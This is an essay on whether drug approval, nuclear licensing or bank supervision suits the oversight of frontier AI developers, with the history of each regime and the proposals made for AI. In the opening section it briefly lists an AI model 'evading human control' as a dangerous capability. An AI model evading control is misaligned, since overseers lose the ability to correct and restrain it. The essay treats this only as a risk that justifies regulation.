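# Bank Supervision, Drug Approval and Nuclear Licensing as Models for Overseeing Frontier AI

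## Three ways to oversee a dangerous industry

Frontier AI oversight comprises the laws, institutions and proposals through which governments monitor and restrain the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States has no agency that licenses or supervises those companies. People who want one usually point to an existing agency in another field, and the debate keeps returning to three models, which are new drug approval, nuclear reactor licensing and bank supervision.

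A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the category as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under these definitions, a model can drop out of the category simply because better ones appear. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper proposing rules for frontier models, instead defines them as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

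General-purpose AI models raise a question of oversight because nobody fixes their uses in advance. A drug treats a condition and a reactor makes electricity, but the same AI model can draft a letter, write software or help someone attack a computer network. *Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three resulting difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built. The developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use. The capabilities also tend to spread to other people and firms. A summary of the paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, lists designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control as examples of dangerous capabilities. By default, the company decides whether to release a model, and the people who would suffer from such harms have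 no part in the decision.

### The agencies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. It also regulates medical devices, most food, and cosmetics, but under quite different rules.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* dates the agency to 1974 and describes it as shielded, until recently, from political and industry influence. In 2025, executive orders gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and required shorter licensing timelines. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine NRC's proposed FY 2027 budget* (2026), a senator linked the agency's updated mission statement to the goal of expanding nuclear capacity, which the NRC is to serve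 by "enabling the safe and secure use" of radioactive material and nuclear energy. Anyone who proposes the NRC as a model therefore has to specify whether they mean the agency before or after the 2025 changes.

Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined. State agencies have their own examiners and supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Most of those banks also have a federal supervisor.

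### Approval, staged licensing and supervision

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, complains that discussion of an FDA for AI has relied on "vague metaphors". *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) offers a definition instead. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell all or part of it. Both the compulsory experiment and the veto are necessary, so Carpenter does not count the common requirement that a business pay a fee, pass a test or fill in a form before it opens. He attributes the main expense to the experiments, which the regulator shapes and observes, rather than to the agency's decision.

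Staged licensing requires a company to get separate permission for each successive step, and each point it may not pass without permission is called a gate. In the classic nuclear version, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to run it. This differs from drug approval partly in timing. A drug company brings the FDA a finished molecule and a file of trial results, whereas a reactor builder first seeks permission before the reactor exists, so officials have to judge a design, a site and the applicant's competence.

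Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials with broad access to information and discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, also divides it into access and discretion. Supervisors can obtain documents, sit in on meetings and question staff at any level without first opening a formal investigation. They can then choose among responses that range from informal advice to an order delaying a product. Supervision differs most sharply from drug approval and nuclear licensing in that no application need be pending. A bank examiner can visit on any working day and ask how the bank is measuring a particular risk.

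AI policy debates often mix these regimes up with lighter instruments. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, give definitions that help in telling them apart:

- *Registration* obliges developers or deployers to give the government information about their systems.
- *Mandatory disclosure* obliges them to give information to the public, for example about training data or performance.
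- *Audits* put an auditor to work checking that a system complies with a rule or standard, before or after release.

Liability, which their list leaves out, lets an injured person sue for compensation once harm has occurred.

None of these instruments on its own gives an official a veto or continuing discretion. Registration comes closest, since a government may ban the use of unregistered models, but a company that files accurate papers has complied, however alarming their contents. An auditor can find a violation but may have no power to stop a release. A court can make a developer pay for harm, and that prospect may make the developer careful, but the court rules only after the harm has occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on frontier models that took effect in 2026, are closer to these lighter instruments than to any of the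 three regimes. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) describes them as imposing transparency and safety obligations on developers.

Guha and colleagues list licensing fourth and define it as any requirement to obtain government approval before a specified activity. That definition covers both the FDA and the NRC, but the narrower terms are worth keeping because a licence to build something and a decision on trial results require different evidence. Carpenter points out that approval regulation coexists with liability and self-regulation, in medicine and elsewhere, so a case for one instrument does not by itself count against another.

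### Five questions for comparing them

The shape of a regime depends most on the regulated unit, meaning the thing to which the law attaches duties. Carpenter observes that in drug regulation this unit is the molecule even more than the firm. For AI, the candidates are the model, the company and the use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the unit should be the large developer, not the model or the use. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at a 2023 Senate hearing, wanted rules for particular uses.

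The next question is whether the state acts before a product exists, before it reaches the public, or throughout its life. A law must also settle who bears the burden of proof and what would meet it. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, holds that the developer must show its system is safe, as a drug company must. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* traces the principle to the early campaigns against adulterated food. A bank in good standing does not have to prove from day to day that it is safe. Its examiners look for weaknesses and must find one before they can demand a remedy.

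The regimes also differ in how much they make public. Outsiders can read much of what the FDA and the NRC rely on, but very little of what bank examiners write. The same issue has arisen for AI. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next month that it had not been released. The last point of comparison is what an agency can order when it finds a problem. A regulator whose only effective power is to shut an operation down may hesitate to use it, so milder powers matter as much as drastic ones.

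| | Drug approval (FDA) | Reactor licensing (NRC) | Bank supervision (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulated unit** | A drug, for stated uses | A plant on a particular site, and the company holding its licence | The bank and the company that owns it |
| **When the state acts** | Before human trials, before sale, and during sale | Before construction, before operation, and during operation | At the grant of a charter and of deposit insurance, then continuously |
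| **Who must prove what** | The company: safety, and substantial evidence of effectiveness | The applicant: reasonable assurance that public health and safety are adequately protected | The founders make a case for the charter; after that, examiners judge "safety and soundness" |
| **What the public sees** | Much of the review behind an approval, minus trade secrets | Most applications, safety reviews and inspection reports, minus security and proprietary material | Financial reports and formal orders, but not ratings or examiners' criticisms |
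| **What the agency can order** | A halt to a trial, refusal or withdrawal of approval, new warnings, further studies | Refusal, suspension or revocation of a licence, changes to a plant, shutdown, fines | Changes in practice, limits on business, removal of managers, fines |

The column headings simplify the three systems, which all act both before and after a firm enters the market and share features with one another. The FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, requires further trials of drugs already on sale and can take a drug off the market, as Carpenter notes. Most food reaches the shops without the agency's prior approval. The NRC monitors a reactor for as long as it operates, using resident inspectors who, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, keep offices at the plants. Banks also need approval to operate.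 Koonin writes that a bank cannot do without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and attributes the supervisors' leverage to these needs. Wills even names nuclear power and drug safety among the fields where supervision is well established. The headings describe each system's main emphasis, which is a decision about test results for drugs, a sequence of permissions for nuclear plants, and the relationship between agency and firm for banks.

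### Who has proposed them for AI

The idea of an "FDA for algorithms" goes back at least to 2017, according to Carpenter. It reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, alongside Montgomery and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press's *Transcript* of the hearing shows that when a senator pressed for specific rules, Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment". The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Marcus, who said he was no expert on agencies, also asked for a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them.

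At the same hearing Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, cited the NRC, saying that you cannot simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how you build it and the plant needs a licence. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed and proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from developers who break safety standards. Marcus's analogy would require approval before a finished model is released to the public, whereas Graham's, taken literally, would require it before construction, which for an AI model would mean before training.

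In mid-2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, revived the NRC comparison in an interview with the Bucks County Beacon. He named the NRC, along with the federal regulators of electricity and aviation, as a model for an AI agency with safety standards and strict fines. He admired their enforcement ("We can't have a voluntary regime") but did not discuss the step-by-step permissions that set nuclear regulation apart. His remarks are evidence that the NRC's name carries political weight, but they do not amount to a design for an AI agency.

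Bank supervision has had fewer champions in Congress but a more developed academic case. Wills, writing for GovAI, argues that supervision suits a field in which officials know less than the companies and the technology changes quickly. The abstract of the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits it to cases where no other approach would work. This proposal also has a gate, since a developer could not train a model above some threshold of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. By June 2026 the banking analogy had spread to the general press. Koonin, a physicist and former energy official who is sceptical of most AI regulation, called one newspaper's version of it "genuinely thoughtful".

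At the 2023 hearing, Montgomery preferred building on existing agencies to creating a new regulator. Guha and colleagues later argued for caution about licensing, because it would need a dedicated agency and agreed tests, which could take years to set up, and might entrench the few companies able to afford compliance. They also observed that some of the firms asking for licences stood to gain from them. Their longer paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), examines whether each of the four instruments on their list is feasible.

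The Trump administration has rejected licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel through which companies can share models with federal evaluators, and Koonin reports that it bars any reading of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. "There will not be an FDA for AI," said Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Yet only weeks earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had held up a launch by OpenAI. Officials were thus already deciding which models the public could use, but without the kind of statute that defines what evidence the FDA or the NRC asks for. By late July, another template was circulating, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization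 that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) judged that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body for AI.

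## How crises shaped the three regimes

Congress built the three regimes piece by piece, and many of the pieces followed an accident, a panic or a run of deaths. These disasters often determined when Congress acted, but much of what it enacted came from older disputes. This history only partly fits the "tragedy narrative" described by Carpenter and Sin (2007) in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. In that narrative, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unrestrained market, the public protests, and elected officials respond with rules. Its main rival is capture theory, which explains regulation by the regulated industry's own interest in having it.

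### Drug laws from 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave the Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, the job of finding impure and mislabelled products already on sale. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected little conflict. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, he imagined that his chemists would test products and explain the violations to the offenders, who would then comply. Enforcement was slow and penalties were small. Clark Stanley was selling his snake-oil liniment by 1893. The bureau tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine, as Javorsky recounts.

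In 1937, companies in the United States could sell a new drug without the government's permission. That autumn, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that its chemist had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children. A simple toxicity test would have exposed the danger, but no law required one. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

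By then the FDA had wanted a stronger law for years. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists what the agency sought after Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932, including a ban on false therapeutic claims, a clear right to inspect factories, and authority over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. Senate committees held hearings on food and drug bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but none of the bills became law. The Elixir deaths revived the effort and led the bill's drafters to add a requirement that a company show the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 was weaker than approval regulation today, because a company could start selling after a waiting period if the FDA had not objected.

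The best-known test of the 1938 law was thalidomide, which a German company introduced in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey received the American application in 1960, during her first month as an FDA reviewer. According to Javorsky, she knew of neurological side effects in long-term users and judged the company's evidence of safety inadequate. The company's representatives visited her dozens of times, and critics called her a nitpicker. She still had not approved the drug when reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961. At least 10,000 children suffered them. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, but the country did not escape harm entirely, because the American company had given doctors samples for trial use.

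The existing safety requirement, with help from a persistent reviewer, had therefore kept thalidomide off the US market. Congress nevertheless responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which mainly added a requirement to prove effectiveness. Companies now had to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that a drug did what its label claimed. This rule would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

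The bill's history explains this. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his hearings had revealed expensive products with little evidence behind them. His bill was in trouble when news of Kelsey's refusal broke in the summer of 1962. The scandal got it passed, though without most of his price measures. Other parts of the law did address what had gone wrong. Companies now had to obtain patients' informed consent to trials and report adverse effects to the FDA, and a drug could no longer reach the market merely because the agency had missed a deadline.

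Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, credits him with documenting how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to widen their influence over the industry and the medical profession. In Carpenter's theory, an agency that performs well gains a reputation that persuades Congress to give it more room to act. Kelsey received a presidential award in the same year that Congress expanded the FDA's powers.

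### The Atomic Energy Commission and Three Mile Island

Nuclear licensing did not begin in response to an accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made the technology a government monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress opened it to private companies, mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by two Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, explains that the 1954 Act left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

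The same Act required a construction permit and then an operating licence. This arrangement suited a technology that nobody yet understood well, because the AEC could let construction start once it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run without undue risk, and settle the remaining safety questions during construction. It also suited an agency under pressure to get reactors built. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might destroy the industry just as it was starting.

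In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it lacked the information to say that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. That June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he intended to go to the ground-breaking, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The commissioners voted three to one in August to grant it, adding the word "conditional". They refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the experts' report.

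Congress reacted by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. These requirements account for much of the relative openness of nuclear licensing. The AEC disliked them but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which the agency badly wanted. The act helped the industry by providing $500 million of government insurance per reactor.

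By 1971 the AEC was facing disputes over waste heat, low-level radiation and its duties under environmental law. The argument that most exposed its double role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power was over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core if the normal coolant escapes. After small-scale tests went badly, the AEC published interim criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Hearings on the criteria began in early 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to small but important changes in the criteria and revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. Critics said the agency had a conflict of interest.

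Congressional staff considered splitting the agency in 1956 but advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. Support for a split grew in the early 1970s, both among opponents of nuclear power and within the industry. The decisive push came from the Arab oil embargo of 1973, after which President Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster. The reform is now remembered for protecting safety from promotion, but it passed partly because Nixon wanted more reactors. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Research and development went to a separate body.

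The accident came four years later, on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The instruments did not show the operators clearly what was wrong. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it back to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

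Regulators had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, but the Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault that operators made worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. The NRC therefore turned its attention to plants that already had licences. It tightened operator training and testing, created an office to study operating data, stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site and required evacuation plans. It also stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, but it kept the two-step licensing procedure.

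After the Three Mile Island accident, Congress and the NRC's leaders told staff to put existing reactors ahead of new licences, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP, 2026), which wants changes at the agency. Companies complained that the new requirements were a distraction. The accident thus added a good deal of supervision to a regime that Congress had built around permissions.

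### Banks and their examiners

Bank examination is older than the other two regimes, and it began as a way to protect paper money. Before the Civil War, hundreds of state-chartered banks issued their own notes, which were worth only as much as the bank's promise to redeem them in coin. The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 created federally chartered banks whose notes had to be backed by US government bonds. They also created the Comptroller of the Currency, with a corps of examiners. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, point out that Congress said little about what the examiners should do. Even the timing of visits was left to the Comptroller, who could send examiners as often as he thought "necessary and proper".

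Although the government bonds backing the notes made them safe, the banks themselves could still fail. In 1869 Comptroller Hiland Hulburd wrote that he could not protect the currency without placing some restrictions on lending, because a bank's ability to pay depended on its reserves and the quality of its loans. Deposits, which were not backed by government bonds, then overtook notes as the main form of money. Conti-Brown and Vanatta put deposits at $1.70 for each dollar of currency in 1867 and more than $10 by 1914.

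The government examined banks instead of approving their products partly because a bank's ability to honour its deposits depends on its loans, which change every working day. Deposit accounts are much alike from bank to bank, so approving one would have told an official little about whether the bank could honour it a year later. Governments did control entry through charters, and in the early nineteenth century some state legislators looked into the founders' character before granting one. From the late 1830s the states made charters much easier to get, and Congress later relaxed the terms for national banks. That left officials to rely on periodic visits, in which examiners graded loans, commented on the competence of the president and cashier, and even described the safe.

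Short of closing a bank, early examiners could only advise and scold when they found problems. Charles Callender, one of the first examiners, extorted money from failing banks while keeping them open, and three of them collapsed in 1871. A decade later Comptroller John Jay Knox conceded that no examiner could unravel months of false bookkeeping in a day or two, and told bank directors to watch their own staff.

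Examination also could not stop a panic. When depositors rushed for their money, as they did in 1873, 1884, 1893 and 1907, even a sound bank needed cash, and the Comptroller had none to lend. In 1873 the New York Clearinghouse, a private association of banks, pooled its members' reserves to supply cash, but it refused to do so in later panics. After the panic of 1907 a new Comptroller, Lawrence Murray, asked Congress to take his office "out of the category of a common scold". The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 created a lender that could supply cash to banks with good assets and had its own examiners to judge the loans it accepted as security. The act also put the Comptroller's examiners, who had been paid a fee for each examination, on salaries.

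Banks still kept failing, at a rate of 52 a month in 1925, most of them small rural banks outside the federal system. As the Depression deepened, supervisors left many banks open despite knowing how weak they were, because they feared what closing them would do to depositors and towns. In March 1933 Roosevelt shut every bank in the country, and federal officials worked day and night to decide which could reopen. By keeping the weak ones closed, the government in effect vouched for the rest. The Banking Act of 1933 made part of that promise permanent by creating the FDIC, which at first insured deposits up to $2,500. The Act also ended the rule that made shareholders in national banks liable for losses beyond what they had invested. Examiners now had a clearer reason to judge how a bank was run, since the government would pay if the bank failed.

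Conti-Brown and Vanatta contrast the history of bank supervision with Carpenter's account of the FDA, in which drug officials won authority through success. Congress has repeatedly blamed bank supervisors for a crisis and then given them more discretion, because it wanted somebody to manage risks it was unwilling to forbid.

### Fitted to the hazard or accidents of politics

Anyone who cites these regimes as models for AI assumes that each took its form because that form suited the danger it addressed. A legislature could then study a new danger and choose the form that fits it. But if the forms are accidents of politics, a legislature that copies one will also copy features that have little to do with the danger.

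The argument that bank and drug regulators ended up with tools suited to their fields rests on trial and error. Inspection was the older tool, and Congress had used it for imported medicines and steamship boilers before it applied it to national banks. The 1906 drug law also relied on inspection. It failed in 1937 because people had swallowed the product before any government chemist could test it, and Congress then moved the check earlier. Bank examination failed at least as often, yet Congress never replaced it with advance approval of loans or accounts. It added a lender to banks, a deposit insurer and more examiners instead. In both fields, the tool that survived checks at the point when an official can learn something useful. Trial results stay useful because a drug's chemistry doesn't change afterward, whereas a bank's loans change after an examiner's visit.

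Other countries provide some support. Sweden formalized bank supervision in 1909 and Japan in 1916, and most other developed countries did so after the crises of the 1930s. According to Javorsky, almost every country now has some version of the FDA. This evidence is weaker than it looks because governments copy one another, and many had the American agencies as a model.

Hazards do not explain many other features of the three regimes, however. The effectiveness rule came out of an inquiry into prices, and an oil embargo hastened the creation of the NRC. Walker and Wellock call the 40-year term of a reactor licence a "rather arbitrary compromise" based on how long utilities took to pay off coal- and oil-fired plants. Medical devices came under federal law in 1938 along with drugs, but the timeline *History of Federal Regulation* dates the Medical Device Amendments, which required advance approval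 for the riskiest devices, to 1976. Patients had faced similar dangers in the meantime. Even the 1906 Act was part of a wider movement. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, place it in a period when federal authority was also growing over banking, insurance, transport and competition.

Bank supervision has the most accidental structure of the three regimes. American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision* recounts that Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Roosevelt, wanted the Fed to be the only federal bank supervisor and made his continued service depend on the president's support. Three agencies still share the job. A reviewer in Central Banking's *Book notes* doubts that anyone starting from scratch would have invented the American arrangement. Conti-Brown and Vanatta agree that it owes more to historical quirks than to design. They also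 argue that supervision never reaches a final form, because each generation renegotiates how much risk the public will carry.

Much of the disagreement fades once the choice of regulatory tool is separated from the details. Politics explains the number of agencies, the dates of the laws and the length of a licence. It explains less well why each regime chose its main tool, such as clinical trials for drugs. The rule that drugs must be shown to work is the hard case, because it is central to modern drug approval but had little to do with the disaster that led to its passage. That origin does not make it a bad rule, since officials can weigh a drug's risks sensibly only if they know its benefits. Anyone borrowing a feature of these regimes for AI oversight has to ask what it does now rather than rely on its history.

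If regulatory tools should be chosen to fit the hazard, lawmakers can choose them before a disaster. With drugs, 105 people died in 1937 before Congress gave regulators the power Kelsey later needed to hold back thalidomide. But to choose well, lawmakers have to understand the hazard. Nuclear power is the only one of the three for which Congress wrote the licensing rules before there was a commercial industry. Safety reviews were therefore compulsory from the first plant onwards, but the agency promoting nuclear power was also in charge of safety, and 25 years later regulators were still focused on the wrong kind of accident. AI developers themselves may not know what a model can do, so a legislature acting early would need a way to collect reports from systems in use and change the rules in response.

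If accident is the better explanation, a bill's details deserve more suspicion than its general approach, and its drafters may not control when it passes. The food and drug bills of the 1930s failed until the Elixir deaths, and Congress created a central bank only after several panics. When Congress does act, it tends to use whatever draft is ready, as it did with Kefauver's. People who want a particular regime for AI would then benefit from writing the text beforehand and removing anything included only because the FDA or the NRC has it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly treats the agency's past as a set of lessons, not a road map. It quotes Andrew Tutt, an early proponent of an FDA for algorithms, who hoped that studying the agency's crises would help lawmakers avoid repeating them.

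## How drug approval works and what it presupposes

The FDA starts regulating a new drug years before it goes on sale and continues for as long as it is sold. Suppose a company has a molecule that lowers blood pressure in animals and wants to sell it in the United States.

### From the animal tests to the label

The company first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, the manufacturing method and a plan for the first human trial. If the agency does not object within 30 days and an independent ethics board approves, the trial can begin. The FDA can halt it later if volunteers appear to be in danger.

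Human testing usually runs in three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen mostly healthy people take the drug so that researchers can see how the body handles it and which doses are toxic. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and supplies most of the "substantial evidence" of effectiveness that the law requires. The company runs and pays for the trials, but it normally discusses the design of the large ones with the FDA beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that the regulator learns the results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though less precisely.

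If the results are good, the company files a new drug application, a huge dossier of trial data, manufacturing records and a proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug promises a significant improvement over existing treatments. The agency negotiates these goals with the industry, whose fees help pay for the reviews, and consults patient groups and others. The current goals cover fiscal years 2023 to 2027, according to the FDA's report on meeting them. The AI Now Institute objects that the industry has leverage over the agency because the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies.

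Physicians, statisticians and chemists at the agency review the dossier and often rerun the company's analyses. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the trial sites. If a hard question remains, the FDA can put it to a committee of outside experts, who usually discuss it in public and vote, but the agency doesn't have to follow their advice. The agency then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing deficiencies it can try to fix. Approval covers a particular label, which states who the drug is for, the dose and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company may not promote it for those uses.

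### After approval

A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. Companies must therefore send the FDA the reports of harm they receive after a drug goes on sale, and doctors and patients can report to the agency directly. The FDA can order new warnings, the most serious of which appear in a box at the top of the label. If a drug is useful but unusually dangerous, the agency can restrict its distribution, for example to specially certified pharmacies. It can also withdraw approval, although companies often pull a drug first. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes.

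The FDA can also call for more research after approval. A postmarketing requirement is a study the company must carry out by law, and a postmarketing commitment is one it has promised in writing. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, followed up the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments (31%) and submitted another eight for review. Of the 20 drugs in the study, eight had gone through an expedited review. Those eight had a median of 5.1 years of clinical testing, compared with 7.5 years for the others (Fox News, 2015). By 2013, five of the 20 had received a new or expanded boxed warning, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

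More recent figures for compulsory studies are only a little better. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers 316 requirements the agency imposed in fiscal year 2018. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 112 of them (35%) and were behind schedule on 75 (24%). The FDA had released companies from another 64, typically because a study was no longer feasible or useful. Companies had done much better on their voluntary commitments from the same year, fulfilling 69 of 100, perhaps because they tend to promise studies they expect to finish.

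Most studies eventually end. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks 1,636 obligations that were open in September 2007, and the agency had closed 98% of them by the end of 2024. That figure includes obligations that the FDA dropped, which made up about a quarter of the total in its main drug centre. Europe had a worse record in one comparison of cancer drugs, *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*. Companies had met all their obligations on time for five of 17 US approvals and late for eight more, but had met them all on time for only one European approval.

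A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study without good cause breaks the law, and the FDA can take action against it. But the company is already selling the drug, so it has a reason to delay a study that might produce bad news. According to AI Now, the FDA's power drops significantly once a product reaches the market. A law that let developers release AI models early in exchange for promises of later testing would rely on enforcement after release, the stage at which drug regulation is weakest.

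### Why a veto makes firms test

The FDA's power before approval comes from combining a veto with compulsory testing. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models the process as a game between a firm and a regulator. The quality of the firm's product, *x*, is an uncertain number between 0 and 1, and the firm has a better estimate of it than the regulator does. The firm can apply for approval, give up, or pay for a trial whose result both sides see. It has time for at most two trials. If the regulator approves the product, the firm earns *x* minus its costs, while the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the minimum quality it wants. The firm therefore profits from mediocre products that the regulator would rather keep off the market.

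A numerical example shows how this leads to testing. Suppose that a firm's private knowledge of a strong product is equivalent to four successes in ten trials, an estimate of 0.40, and that a weak product rates three in ten, or 0.30. The regulator requires at least 0.41, so it would reject both on this evidence alone. One successful trial raises the strong product to five in eleven, or 0.45, which is enough. The same success raises the weak product to only 0.36, and it needs a second to reach five in twelve, just under 0.42. Without a regulator, neither firm in the model would run a trial, because trials cost money and any product brings in some revenue. Real firms also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, which the model leaves out.

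The regulator sees the trials but not the firm's private estimate, so it still makes mistakes. The prospect of rejection deters firms from submitting the worst products, but some that fall just short of the standard are approved. Carpenter and Ting also assembled records of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials over about 30 years. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them, about one in six, to the FDA. Most drugs that drop out therefore do so before the agency makes a decision. The figure does not measure the effect of the veto, because many of the unsubmitted drugs would have failed anyway for scientific or commercial reasons.

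Carpenter and Ezell add a longer-term incentive for companies to behave well. Drug companies make more money from new products than old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company will soon need the FDA's approval again. Frontier developers also depend on a stream of new releases, so an AI regulator with the power to veto them could have similar leverage.

The AI Now Institute values the knowledge this system produces as much as the safety of any one drug. It cites Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and doctors and insurers can use the results to refuse a poor drug that the FDA approved. The comparison with AI is attractive because developers know much more about their models than anyone else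 does, but a regulator with a veto can only obtain evidence that some test can produce. AI Now points out that the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make specific claims that anyone could check the way a trial checks whether a pill lowers blood pressure.

### The conditions, applied to frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because several conditions hold, some of them so familiar that they are easy to overlook. They then ask whether frontier AI meets these conditions.

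**Drug approval presupposes an identifiable product.** Every pill of a given drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A customer can fine-tune an AI model, meaning train it further on new data, or add scaffolding, the software that gives it tools or memory. Either step may change the risk, and officials may then learn little about one version from a test result or an accident report on another. A failed drug is harmless once it is abandoned, but a thief could steal and run a model that its developer had decided never to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run.

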